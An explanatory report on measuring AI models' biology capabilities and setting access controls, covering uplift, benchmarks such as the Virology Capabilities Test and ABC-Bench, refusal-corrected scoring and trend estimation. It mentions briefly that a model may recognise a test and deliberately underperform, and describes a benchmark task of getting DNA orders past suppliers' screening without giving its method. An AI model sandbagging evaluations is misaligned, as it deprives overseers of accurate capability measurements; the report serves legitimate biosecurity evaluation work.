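# Measuring AI progress on biology tasks and setting access restrictions that last

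## What dual-use biology capability and access controls are

Dual-use biology is knowledge or skill that serves medicine and research but could also help someone cause harm. Access controls are the measures an AI developer uses to decide which biological requests its model will answer, and for whom. Developers need these controls because large language models, the general-purpose systems behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google DeepMind's Gemini, learn from scientific papers and textbooks, among other sources, and several now outscore human specialists on biology tests relevant to misuse.

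Live vaccines are a harmless example of dual use, because their makers have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A request for help with that work looks much the same from a vaccine team as from a would-be attacker, and a sophisticated attacker can exploit the resemblance. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. Sorting topics into safe and dangerous is therefore not enough, and a developer also has to ask what an answer adds to what a particular kind of person could already do.

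### Five kinds of biological work

Calling a model "good at biology" is too vague, because biological work includes at least five kinds of task. Written knowledge is what textbooks, papers and databases contain. Tacit knowledge is practical laboratory skill that people rarely write down and usually learn by doing. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the examples of subtle visual cues to the timing of a reaction and unwritten parts of a procedure. Planning means choosing a route to a goal and ordering its stages, taking into account time, money and what is likely to fail. Computer work includes analyzing genetic data, designing proteins and writing code for laboratory instruments. Bench work means physically handling cells, liquids and equipment.

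These categories overlap. Working out why an experiment failed takes both written and tacit knowledge. Laboratory robots also turn some bench work into computer work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes three experiments in which a model wrote scripts and a robot followed them, assembling DNA with the expected sequences.

Models learn from text and, as expected, testers generally find them strongest on knowledge that people have written down. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks on their own), notes that many widely used biology tests pose short-answer or multiple-choice questions. Models also do well on harder questions in the same written format. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting,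 a skill that people can't learn from textbooks alone. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models at the time scored between 55% and 61%.

The same article, however, describes a randomised trial in which AI models gave no significant uplift on laboratory tasks. Active Site, another non-profit, had 153 people with minimal experience of biology attempt the tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, said that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Such answers do more harm in the laboratory than on a quiz, because one mistake can spoil every later step.

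Long tasks are hard for a related reason. If a model gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time and nobody catches its mistakes, it completes the whole sequence only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Success therefore depends largely on noticing mistakes and recovering from them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which describes the new models' abilities and risks, reports that expert testers praised the model's command of the literature and its skill at combining fields, but that Anthropic judged it weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors.

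Models' abilities vary even among tasks done on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that general-purpose models matched or beat specialised biology software on most protein tasks but were clearly weak at predicting a complete protein structure. Laboratory tests of the models' protein designs were done with a partner company, Onava.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give tacit knowledge. Chan and colleagues read the evidence as showing that models help mainly with digital tasks, and that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. Brent and McKelvey, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the tacit knowledge barrier and may create a false sense of security. The Active Site trial supports Chan and colleagues'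 reading, but its participants used models from mid-2025, and later releases have surpassed those. It seems safest to treat the barrier as real but its size as uncertain. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think-tank RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is only one small step on a long pathway to an attack. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately.

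### Uplift and its yardsticks

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with a stated reference source alone, measured as the score with the model minus the score with the reference source. A reference source is whatever a person could use without the model, such as a search engine, a textbook, a journal article, a human expert or an older AI model. Readers can't interpret an uplift figure unless they know which source was used. Suppose novices score 30 out of 100 on a task with the internet, 45 with the internet and a model, and 50 with the internet and a specialist on the telephone. The model gives 15 points of uplift over the internet alone, but none over the internet and a specialist, because novices score 5 points lower with the model than with the specialist.

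Published uses of "uplift" differ in what they compare the model with. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), compared novices who had a model with novices who had only the internet. Anthropic also used the internet as its baseline in 2025, as the most easily accessible alternative. A year later, it described "significant uplift" as capabilities that a malicious user "could not find anywhere else", a far more demanding comparison. Chan and colleagues define capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. That definition includes no baseline, so it can't be quantified as it stands.

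Much of the early argument depended on which source of information a model was compared with. Sceptics held that a model could not give an attacker anything a search engine did not already offer. Jasper Götting of SecureBio replies, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that typing a question and getting the information already assembled is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". He is surely right that information can be public without a particular person being able to find it. But the sceptics' point still holds where a plain search does bring up the answer, because refusing to give it then protects nobody.

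An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same test as the model, under stated conditions. The baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test is 22%, and the key condition is that each virologist answered questions within their own field. A model that beats an expert baseline has outscored people on a test, but showing whether it makes people better at the work requires a trial with human participants.

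Developers tie such measurements to decisions by setting capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, which it described in plain terms in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the expert talent whose scarcity limits the development of novel ones. The words "meaningfully" and "functionally" leave room for judgement. Anthropic conceded in June that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and treated Mythos 5 as having passed it.

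### Kinds of access control

Developers have five main ways of limiting who gets what from a model:

- They can train the model itself to refuse certain requests.
- They can run a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and flags those that fall under a restriction.
- They can use fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.
- They can offer verified access (developers also call it trusted access), which is wider use of a model for people or organisations whose identity and purpose they have checked.
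- They can withhold the model from general release.

Refusal training and classifiers look the same to a user but can fail separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the OpenAI model that rarely refused one set of misuse-related requests when its classifiers were switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester who saw only those versions would have missed the weakness in the refusal training.

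Fallback is the least disruptive of the five for an ordinary user. When a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, the app tells the user and answers with the most recent Claude Opus model, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic says that a company calling Claude Fable 5 from its own software gets a refusal unless it has set up fallback.

Verified access separates what a model can do from what a given customer may do with it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* presents Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on, while only vetted organisations get Mythos 5.2, with life scientists applying through a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour) as its flagship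 GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI added no training data, and changed only the limit on what the model answers and who may use it. There is a second benefit, which NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) stresses: a provider that knows its users has a foundation for overseeing what they do with the tool. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity.)

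The bluntest control is to withhold a model from general release. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, citing a large increase in capabilities, and gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

### Why restrictions go out of date

Any rule about access depends on how the model compares with whatever else a person could use, and both change over time.

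One possible access rule allows a model to provide anything a textbook offers. This is appealing because refusing to repeat a textbook inconveniences students and stops no one. But the rule works only while the model's answer is about as useful as the textbook's. A later model may answer the same question by weighing conflicting sources, fitting the advice to the user's circumstances and explaining what went wrong last time. The rule would still allow that answer because the topic is in the textbook, even though the answer is now much more useful than the textbook's.

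A rule that restricts one model also fails when an unrestricted model matches it. The most likely match is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most of the controls above depend on the developer running the model on its own computers or choosing its customers. Guerra points out that developers can no longer enforce safety controls once the weights are public. Her team found the capabilities of the open-weight models it tested "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, the most advanced at a given time. The restriction then still burdens honest researchers, while a determined attacker can use the unrestricted model instead.

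*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small and harmless case. The blogger, who is a researcher, and a colleague asked two Claude models and four leading open-weight models a question about preparing samples for clinical metagenomics, the sequencing of all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and every other model answered. The colleague, an expert in the subject, gave two of the open-weight answers 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer 75%. This was one prompt, and the colleague had also written the question he graded. The refusal added no safety on that question, but the test can't show that open-weight models match closed ones on harder work. A developer would have to check that separately for each kind of task.

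The two failures call for opposite remedies. Old permissions become too loose when a model becomes more useful than anything else a person could use, and old restrictions become too tight when the alternatives catch up. Both can happen to the same model in the same month, on different tasks, and poor measurement makes either hard to spot. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) said that uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make it harder to set credible baselines, track change and design safeguards "that remain valid as capabilities evolve".

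### From little measurable uplift to significant uplift

Chan and colleagues recount that studies from 2024 found little or no measurable uplift from AI models over the internet. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training. Anthropic called this step "a precautionary decision". By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

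These statements do not form a single series, because the worry in 2025 was about people with a basic scientific education, whereas Anthropic's sentence of June 2026 is about capable teams with money. Part of the change is therefore in whom the developers were asking about. The newer claims also rest heavily on the developer's own judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic's assessment of that later model relies largely on subjective evidence, and that the company disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. Outside groups have tested some models. In December 2026, SecureBio found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up.

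## Choosing biology tests and reading their scores

Like most such claims, SecureBio's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is highly capable in biology is based on a set of tests. Each test samples one kind of work in one format, and its score measures little beyond ability at that work. SecureBio designs its tests with this limit in mind. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) explains that each test should measure a single ability, and that testers then combine several to cover a whole route to harm.

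A developer setting access rules has to start by deciding which ability to test. Knowing the facts, helping someone whose experiment has failed, and doing the computer work unaided are different abilities, and neither of the first two shows whether a model has the third.

### Written knowledge

Multiple-choice tests are the cheapest to run. GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, has a biology part that works as a general check on a model's knowledge but has no special connection with misuse. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge more closely connected with misuse. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published its 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, each with four possible answers, in *The WMDP Benchmark*. To avoid publishing the most dangerous knowledge, they asked about knowledge that leads up to it or is closely related to it. At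 least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

WMDP also had a second job, which was to check whether "unlearning" had worked, meaning the deliberate removal of a subject from a trained model. That may be why many of the questions resemble a science quiz, as Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, suggest. (They wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and count 1,273 questions in WMDP's biology part.)

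A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Scores are now high. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), OpenAI's o1 got about 87% and human experts 60%. Guessing raises both figures, because someone who knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right. The usual correction subtracts 25 points and divides by 0.75, which gives about 83% for o1 and 47% for the experts.

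Other public knowledge tests show similar results. In 2025, RAND published a survey of the field, *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Sunishchal Dev and colleagues. Ho and Berg used Dev's data to make a chart in which models mostly score below the experts in early 2023 and then pass them on most tests. Developers therefore learn little from giving a knowledge test to a leading model. Such a test is still useful for a model whose developer has tried to remove the knowledge, because a low score would be informative.

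### Research skills

LAB-Bench, from the non-profit FutureHouse, tests tasks that a research assistant does, such as reading papers, interpreting figures and working with genetic sequences, rather than knowledge of facts. For one part, ProtocolQA, FutureHouse introduced errors into published protocols, the written procedures that laboratories follow, and asked models to find the errors. In April 2025, AI Frontiers reported that o3, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 78% on ProtocolQA and human experts scored 79%.

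Ho and Berg doubt that the planted errors resemble the ones people really make, and they point out that anyone following a published protocol can read the correct version. This is a serious problem for estimating misuse, because a model adds little by correcting a mistake that only the test introduced. It matters much less to a teacher who wants to know whether a model can check a student's written plan.

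Newer tests address some of these problems. *K-Bench* (2026) introduces a test made from scientists' real requests to an AI agent and describes two other new tests. LABBench2 revises the FutureHouse suite to use more realistic settings and has models answer in their own words. BenchBench-Protocol, from the software company Benchling, uses scientists' real edits to published protocols. *LifeSciBench* (2026) covers a wider range of professional tasks and is much harder. The best of five models passed 36.1% of its tasks, and there were 171 tasks that no model passed.

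Free-response questions rule out lucky guesses, but someone has to grade the answers. Graders usually follow a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain, and the grader is often a second AI model. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested an automated grader at RAND and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. Until someone does that study, scores from automated graders include an unknown amount of grading error, and comparing two models is fair only if the same grader marked both models' answers.

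### Troubleshooting and the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to measuring the help that a working scientist wants. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists, with almost six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, with neither side knowing the other's identity. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts answered correctly using a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each presents an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

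Ho and Berg explain that SecureBio recommends a version of the test in which each question lists several statements, and a person or model earns credit only by picking all the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. Under this rule, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

The scoring rule accounts for much of the experts' low score. If each question had five statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the virologist would get a whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.74^5). On the same assumptions, o3's score of 43.8% in April 2025 corresponds to judging about 85% of statements correctly, so the model was clearly ahead but didn't know twice as much virology.

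The virologists saw only parts of the test, so the fairest comparison scores them and the models on the same questions. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists on those questions. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat all of them and scored 52.0% on the full test.

The comparison also depends on the official answers, which are what a few virologists agreed on. An expert who correctly disagreed with them would be marked wrong. SecureBio thinks models do well partly because they have absorbed the written views of a whole field, while each virologist has only their own experience. SecureBio also noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the official answer. A test can't settle such disputes once the models taking it know more than the experts who wrote its answers.

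Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it deals with tacit knowledge. But Cai acknowledges that it covers only single exchanges, with no follow-up when the first suggestion fails. People also have to understand an experiment fairly well before they can describe what went wrong with it. SecureBio accepts this "to some degree", but replies that people can get that understanding from tutorials, manuals and the models themselves.

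### Agents and ABC-Bench

ABC-Bench, also from SecureBio, scores the work an AI agent completes on a computer. The agent gets programming tools and, for some tasks, web search. It attempts one of three tasks: designing DNA fragments that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join, writing code for a liquid-handling robot, or trying to get a DNA order past suppliers' safety checks. SecureBio has not published the instructions for the last task. A program grades each submission against fixed criteria on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

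For comparison, SecureBio hired biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task, could not use AI and received $200 for each task they finished.

| Task | Experts' average | Range across AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Writing code for a robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
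| Getting past order screening | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 (four of eight models; the rest refused all or nearly all attempts) |

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* partly attributes the models' high scores on the first two tasks to good public documentation. The screening task has no published method, and models did worse on it. SecureBio suggests this task may be the more relevant measure for biosecurity, because it depends most on biological creativity and human experts were most competitive on it.

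*ABC-Bench* reports that every model outperformed the median expert on every task. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the median expert on the fragment task scored close to zero. Twelve experts took that task, and their scores can be roughly reconstructed from the published percentiles. A model that scored 0.75 beat seven experts, one that scored 0.76 beat eleven, and one with a perfect 1.00 also beat eleven. Four experts must therefore have scored about 0.75, and one must have scored 1.00. Those five scores add up to 4.00, which is enough to give all twelve experts their reported average of 0.33. The other seven experts, more than half the group, must therefore have scored close to zero.

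*ABC-Bench* gives several reasons why so many experts failed, and most concern the conditions of the test. All three tasks involved writing code, whereas a biologist would normally design fragments by hand or with dedicated software. SecureBio corrected simple typing errors but still found programming mistakes in several submissions. The experts also got no feedback on early tasks that might have helped them with later ones. They worked from an earlier version of the instructions with more hints, while the models had a newer one that SecureBio had refined to bring out the models' best performance. The result is a fair comparison with biologists who have to program alone for an afternoon, but it does not show how the models compare with biologists using their usual tools, which *ABC-Bench* recommends testing next.

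The same caution applies to the virology baseline, because the experts each worked alone, though they could use the internet. The SecureBio virologist who introduced the test recalls that during his doctorate, he and other researchers often took such problems to several colleagues. A laboratory group would probably score higher than its average member, so a model that outscores individual experts may not be better than the help they already get from colleagues.

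### Correcting for refusals

A model that declines a question scores nothing on it, exactly as if it had not known the answer. Testers can remove this effect by calculating a refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions the model tried:

corrected score = raw score ÷ (1 − share of questions refused)

In April 2026, for example, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had switched off the filters that block biological content. The later version refused almost nothing on the question-and-answer tests, but two older models that SecureBio used for comparison refused heavily. On a test about work with especially worrying human pathogens, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%.

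World Class Bio, a SecureBio test of 96 questions on very rare expert knowledge, shows how correcting for refusals can change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.4 had a corrected score of 57.2% and refused about 16% of the questions, so its raw score was about 48% (57.2 × 0.84). GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and refused 4.9%. If 53.2% is a raw score, the corrected score is 55.9%. If it is already corrected, the raw score was 50.6%. Either way, GPT-5.5 is ahead on raw scores and GPT-5.4 is ahead on corrected scores. GPT-5.5's raw lead therefore mainly reflects GPT-5.4's higher refusal rate and is not evidence that GPT-5.5 knows more.

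The correction assumes that a model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. This is doubtful, because models refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. The possible error grows with the number of refusals. If a model correctly answers 70% of the questions it attempts but refuses 35% of the test, its true score could lie anywhere between 45.5% (if it would have got every refused question wrong) and 80.5% (if it would have got them all right). If it refuses 90%, the range is 7% to 97%. SecureBio marks results with many refusals on its charts for this reason. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test after correction, but this is very weak evidence that it would have done so if neither model had refused any questions.

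Deciding what counts as a refusal can also be hard. In another part of the assessment, GPT-5.5 worked as an agent with specialised protein software and often declined, but some of those answers still included material that earned credit. On one task, every run contained a refusal, yet the raw score was above zero. SecureBio's corrected score excludes all runs containing a refusal, leaving no runs to score for that task. A high refusal rate can therefore overstate how much a model has withheld.

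Developers need both scores when they decide on access. The raw score is closer to what an ordinary user would get, if the testers left the normal safeguards on. The corrected score is a better guide to what the model could do if those safeguards failed, or for a verified researcher exempt from them.

### Leaked answers and too little computing time

Unlike refusals, which hide ability, leaked answers make a model look more able than it is. If a test's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model can repeat what it has memorised. A model that can solve 60% of a test but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of it will score 68% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). WMDP is especially exposed because anyone can download it. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* recommends keeping some questions private and adding "canary strings", unusual runs of characters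 that help people find a test's text in training data. A model that does much better on the published questions than on equally hard private ones was probably trained on the answers.

Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too little time, too few tools or poor instructions. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.2 had a corrected score of 56.2%, while GPT-5.2 Pro, which spends more computing time on each answer, scored 63.2%. The uncertainty on the Pro score is almost four points, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. Still, a developer that tested only the standard version could have set its rules for a weaker system than the one some customers were using.

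ABC-Bench's laboratory check is another example. An older OpenAI model had made mistakes in its robot code when it worked alone with a simulator, and *ABC-Bench* suggests that it had not always checked its work. With a real robot, a human assistant passed each error message back to the model until the code ran, and all three attempts succeeded. The assistant contributed no biology, only persistence, which a determined user would also have.

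SecureBio runs every model on its public dashboard with identical settings, which makes comparisons fair but does not guarantee that any model performs at its best. More troublingly, a model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. SecureBio says that nobody has conclusively solved this problem.

### Do benchmarks say anything about real attacks?

Even an accurate score on a biology test doesn't establish that a model could help someone cause harm. In June 2025 Ho and Berg examined how eight AI companies tested for biological risk and found the evidence weak. Automatically marked sets of questions, which they call benchmarks, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already come close to the maximum score on most of the public benchmarks. Other tests were hard to interpret because the companies disclosed so little.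 In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its level of concern at five times that, which would be 125%, without explaining what scale it was using.

Ho and Berg's main criticism is that text-based tests barely measure the physical obstacles that sceptics base their doubts on. An attacker needs equipment, premises and tacit knowledge that people acquire only through hands-on practice. Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But the tests could not rule out the danger either, and Ho and Berg thought Anthropic had largely been right to strengthen its safeguards.

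SecureBio has answered this type of criticism, though without naming Epoch AI. It accepts that laboratory trials with human participants give stronger evidence than benchmarks, and that actual attacks or near misses give the strongest, but it ranks benchmarks above theoretical arguments. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and testers can run it again on every new model for much less. A trial large enough to give a clear result costs millions, and newer models may appear within months. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube studies of a new drug, which help researchers decide what deserves a clinical trial.

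SecureBio builds these tests, so it has an interest in defending them. Its argument about cost is still convincing, and Ho and Berg agree that laboratory trials may be too expensive to repeat for every release. Its claim that benchmarks can rule out danger is now weaker. A model that fails a properly run test probably lacks the ability being tested, but leading models no longer fail most of the tests described above. *LifeSciBench* remains difficult, but a model could fail many of its professional tasks and still be useful to an attacker.

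The Active Site trial is the best available check on Ho and Berg's doubts, and it supports them. It found no significant uplift at a time when o3 was already outscoring 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. But the trial's participants were beginners, while the test measures help with problems that trained people run into. The trial therefore shows that a high score need not translate into success for novices, but not how much the same model would help someone with laboratory experience. Brent and McKelvey's warning about a false sense of security applies to inadequate benchmarks too, so a test that is only loosely connected to real work can make a model seem either more or less dangerous than it is.

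Harder tests may narrow the gap between test scores and real-world risk. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing tasks are no longer informative about new models, but a set of difficult ones still separates them. Recent gains were concentrated in tasks that are relevant to real-world risk in theory, but only trials with people can test that relevance.

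SecureBio's most useful proposal is to link laboratory trials to test scores. Researchers running a trial would record where participants got stuck and which of the model's answers did not help, then find or write test questions on those points. If scores on those questions correlated with laboratory results, a developer could use them to estimate what a new model would add without repeating the whole trial. The link would be especially valuable after a trial that found no uplift, because that result applies only to the models tested, and a developer needs a cheaper way to tell when it no longer holds for newer ones. As a reader commented below SecureBio's article, a model that improves on one with proven uplift presumably provides uplift too, so a positive result stays valid.

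## Estimating how fast models improve

How long a finding of no uplift stays useful depends on how fast models improve. Estimating that rate requires at least two test scores from different dates, and the scores should differ only because the models differ.

### Making scores comparable

Testers make scores comparable by giving every model the same questions, settings and scoring rule. They plot each score against the model's release date rather than the test date, because they may test a model years after it came out. SecureBio (2026) draws its charts this way. It also runs each question-and-answer test at least ten times per model, since a model may answer the same question differently each time.

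Running a model repeatedly on the same questions reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of questions. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, on the Virology Capabilities Test. That margin presumably describes how much the average would change if the model took the same 322 questions again. If the virologists had written 322 different questions, the score could easily have been three points higher or lower (the standard error for that many independent questions is about 2.8 points). Two models that take the same questions share most of this second error, but not all of it, so a small gap that persists across repeated runs may still not reappear on new questions.

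Changes in a test can hide progress. ReproBAIT, another SecureBio test, asks an AI agent to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) put that OpenAI model at 82% of the original tools' performance in June. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that a version of Astra without refusal training scored 83% in SecureBio's testing. The system card also gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 69% on the same six tasks that Astra attempted, so the like-for-like gain was 14 points. Comparing Astra's score with the June figure would show a gain of only one point. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores probably differ because the tasks, the settings or the version of the model changed after June.

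Scoring rules also differ between organisations. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI scored Astra at 55.8%, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score for a pre-release version of the same model was 57.8%. These figures span more than seven points, more than the gain from GPT-5.5 to Astra.

OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit on what a model could do. This is sensible for a safety decision, but it makes trends misleading because a model that refuses more will appear to know more. On OpenAI's private 60-question test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, counting refusals as successes raises Astra's score from 63.3% to 90.0%, a difference of 16 questions. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps on some of its tests mostly to safety training.

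### The record from 2022 to 2025

Justen (2025) published the first systematic series of comparable biology scores in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*. Justen tested 27 models from the major developers, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times on each of eight benchmarks. The benchmarks were the text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of LAB-Bench, the biology questions in GPQA, WMDP and MMLU (a broad test of academic subjects), and PubMedQA, which asks about medical research papers.

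The top score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold. Justen also found that top scores more than doubled on GPQA's biology questions and on two parts of LAB-Bench: ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios, the latter of which involves planning multi-step work with DNA. Telling a model to reason step by step made little difference, but extended reasoning built into the model usually helped. A chart that mixes reasoning settings will therefore partly show differences in reasoning time.

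"Fourfold" is a risky number to extrapolate. It amounts to two doublings in 29 months, or one about every 14 or 15 months. If o3's 43.8% on the full virology test in April 2025 had kept doubling at that pace, the leading model would have scored about 88% by the end of June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol came out that month and scored about 54%. (The comparison applies a rate from the text-only questions to the whole test, but the miss is far too large for that to explain.)

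Justen also put the tests on a common footing by measuring each score from the expert baseline:

normalised score = (model's accuracy − experts' accuracy) ÷ (1 − experts' accuracy)

A model that matches the experts gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. On the full virology test, the experts scored 22.1%, so o3's 43.8% converts to 0.28 and Astra's 57.8% to 0.46. The formula allows several tests to be plotted on one chart, but it depends on the expert baseline being sound and a perfect score being possible.

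### Scores in 2026

In June 2026, SecureBio announced a public dashboard of its scores, which it says covers more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures. SecureBio's main conclusions from it are that frontier models have passed the human expert baselines and that their biological capabilities are still rising. SecureBio's results for three successive OpenAI models show that the rise can be uneven.

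| Model | Virology | Molecular biology | Human pathogens | World Class Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release, April 2026) | 52.0% | 56.2% | 64.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | about 60% | 66.5% | about 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release, September 2026) | 57.8% | – | 65.9% | 61.6% |

Virology scores improved with each model, and Astra's 57.8% was the highest SecureBio had seen on that test. The pathogen scores hardly changed. World Class Bio scores rose sharply and then fell. Part of the rise may come from the version of GPT-5.5 in the first row. The June report places GPT-5.6 Sol only about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. GPT-5.5's score therefore seems to have shifted by six points between assessments, the same as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

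The virology test has the longest record, so it gives the steadiest estimate of how fast models improve. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that collects published scores, lists o1 at 35% in December 2024, o3 at 44% in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% in November 2025. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the best score rose by about 10 percentage points a year. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Astra, the rate was about 13 points a year. From o1 to o3 it was about 24, but those two models are only four months apart, so that rate mostly reflects one strong release. A rate of 10 to 13 points a year is a reasonable estimate for the period since o3, although the scores come from more than one tester. SecureBio later found that Astra was not a distinct step up, which is a reason not to assume a faster rate.

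Ranking models against human experts makes progress look more dramatic, but the ranking soon stops being useful. Cai reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched the median virologist. Once Gemini 3.1 Pro and then GPT-5.5 had beaten every virologist tested, no later model could rank higher, even if it was much better at virology.

### Item response theory

Percentage scores have a subtler problem, which is that equal steps in ability don't produce equal steps in score. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model on one scale. In the common version with two numbers per question, the chance of a correct answer is

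P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that the model answers the question correctly, and θ (theta) is the model's ability. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The question's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes b. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Suppose a question has a = 1 and b = 2, and the ability of a series of models rises by one unit a year.

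| Ability (θ) | Chance of success | Gain on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 2 | 50% | 23 points |
| 3 | 73% | 23 points |
| 4 | 88% | 15 points |

Ability rose steadily throughout, but someone who saw only the percentages would report an acceleration in the second year and a slowdown in the fourth. If ability kept rising at the same pace for two more years, the percentage would rise by 7 points and then 3, which would look like a stall.

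The same formula shows why comparing success rates as multiples is misleading. A rise from 10% to 40% is fourfold and a rise from 40% to 80% is twofold, but on any one question they represent the same gain in ability, because both multiply the odds of a correct answer by six (from 1:9 to 2:3, and from 2:3 to 4:1).

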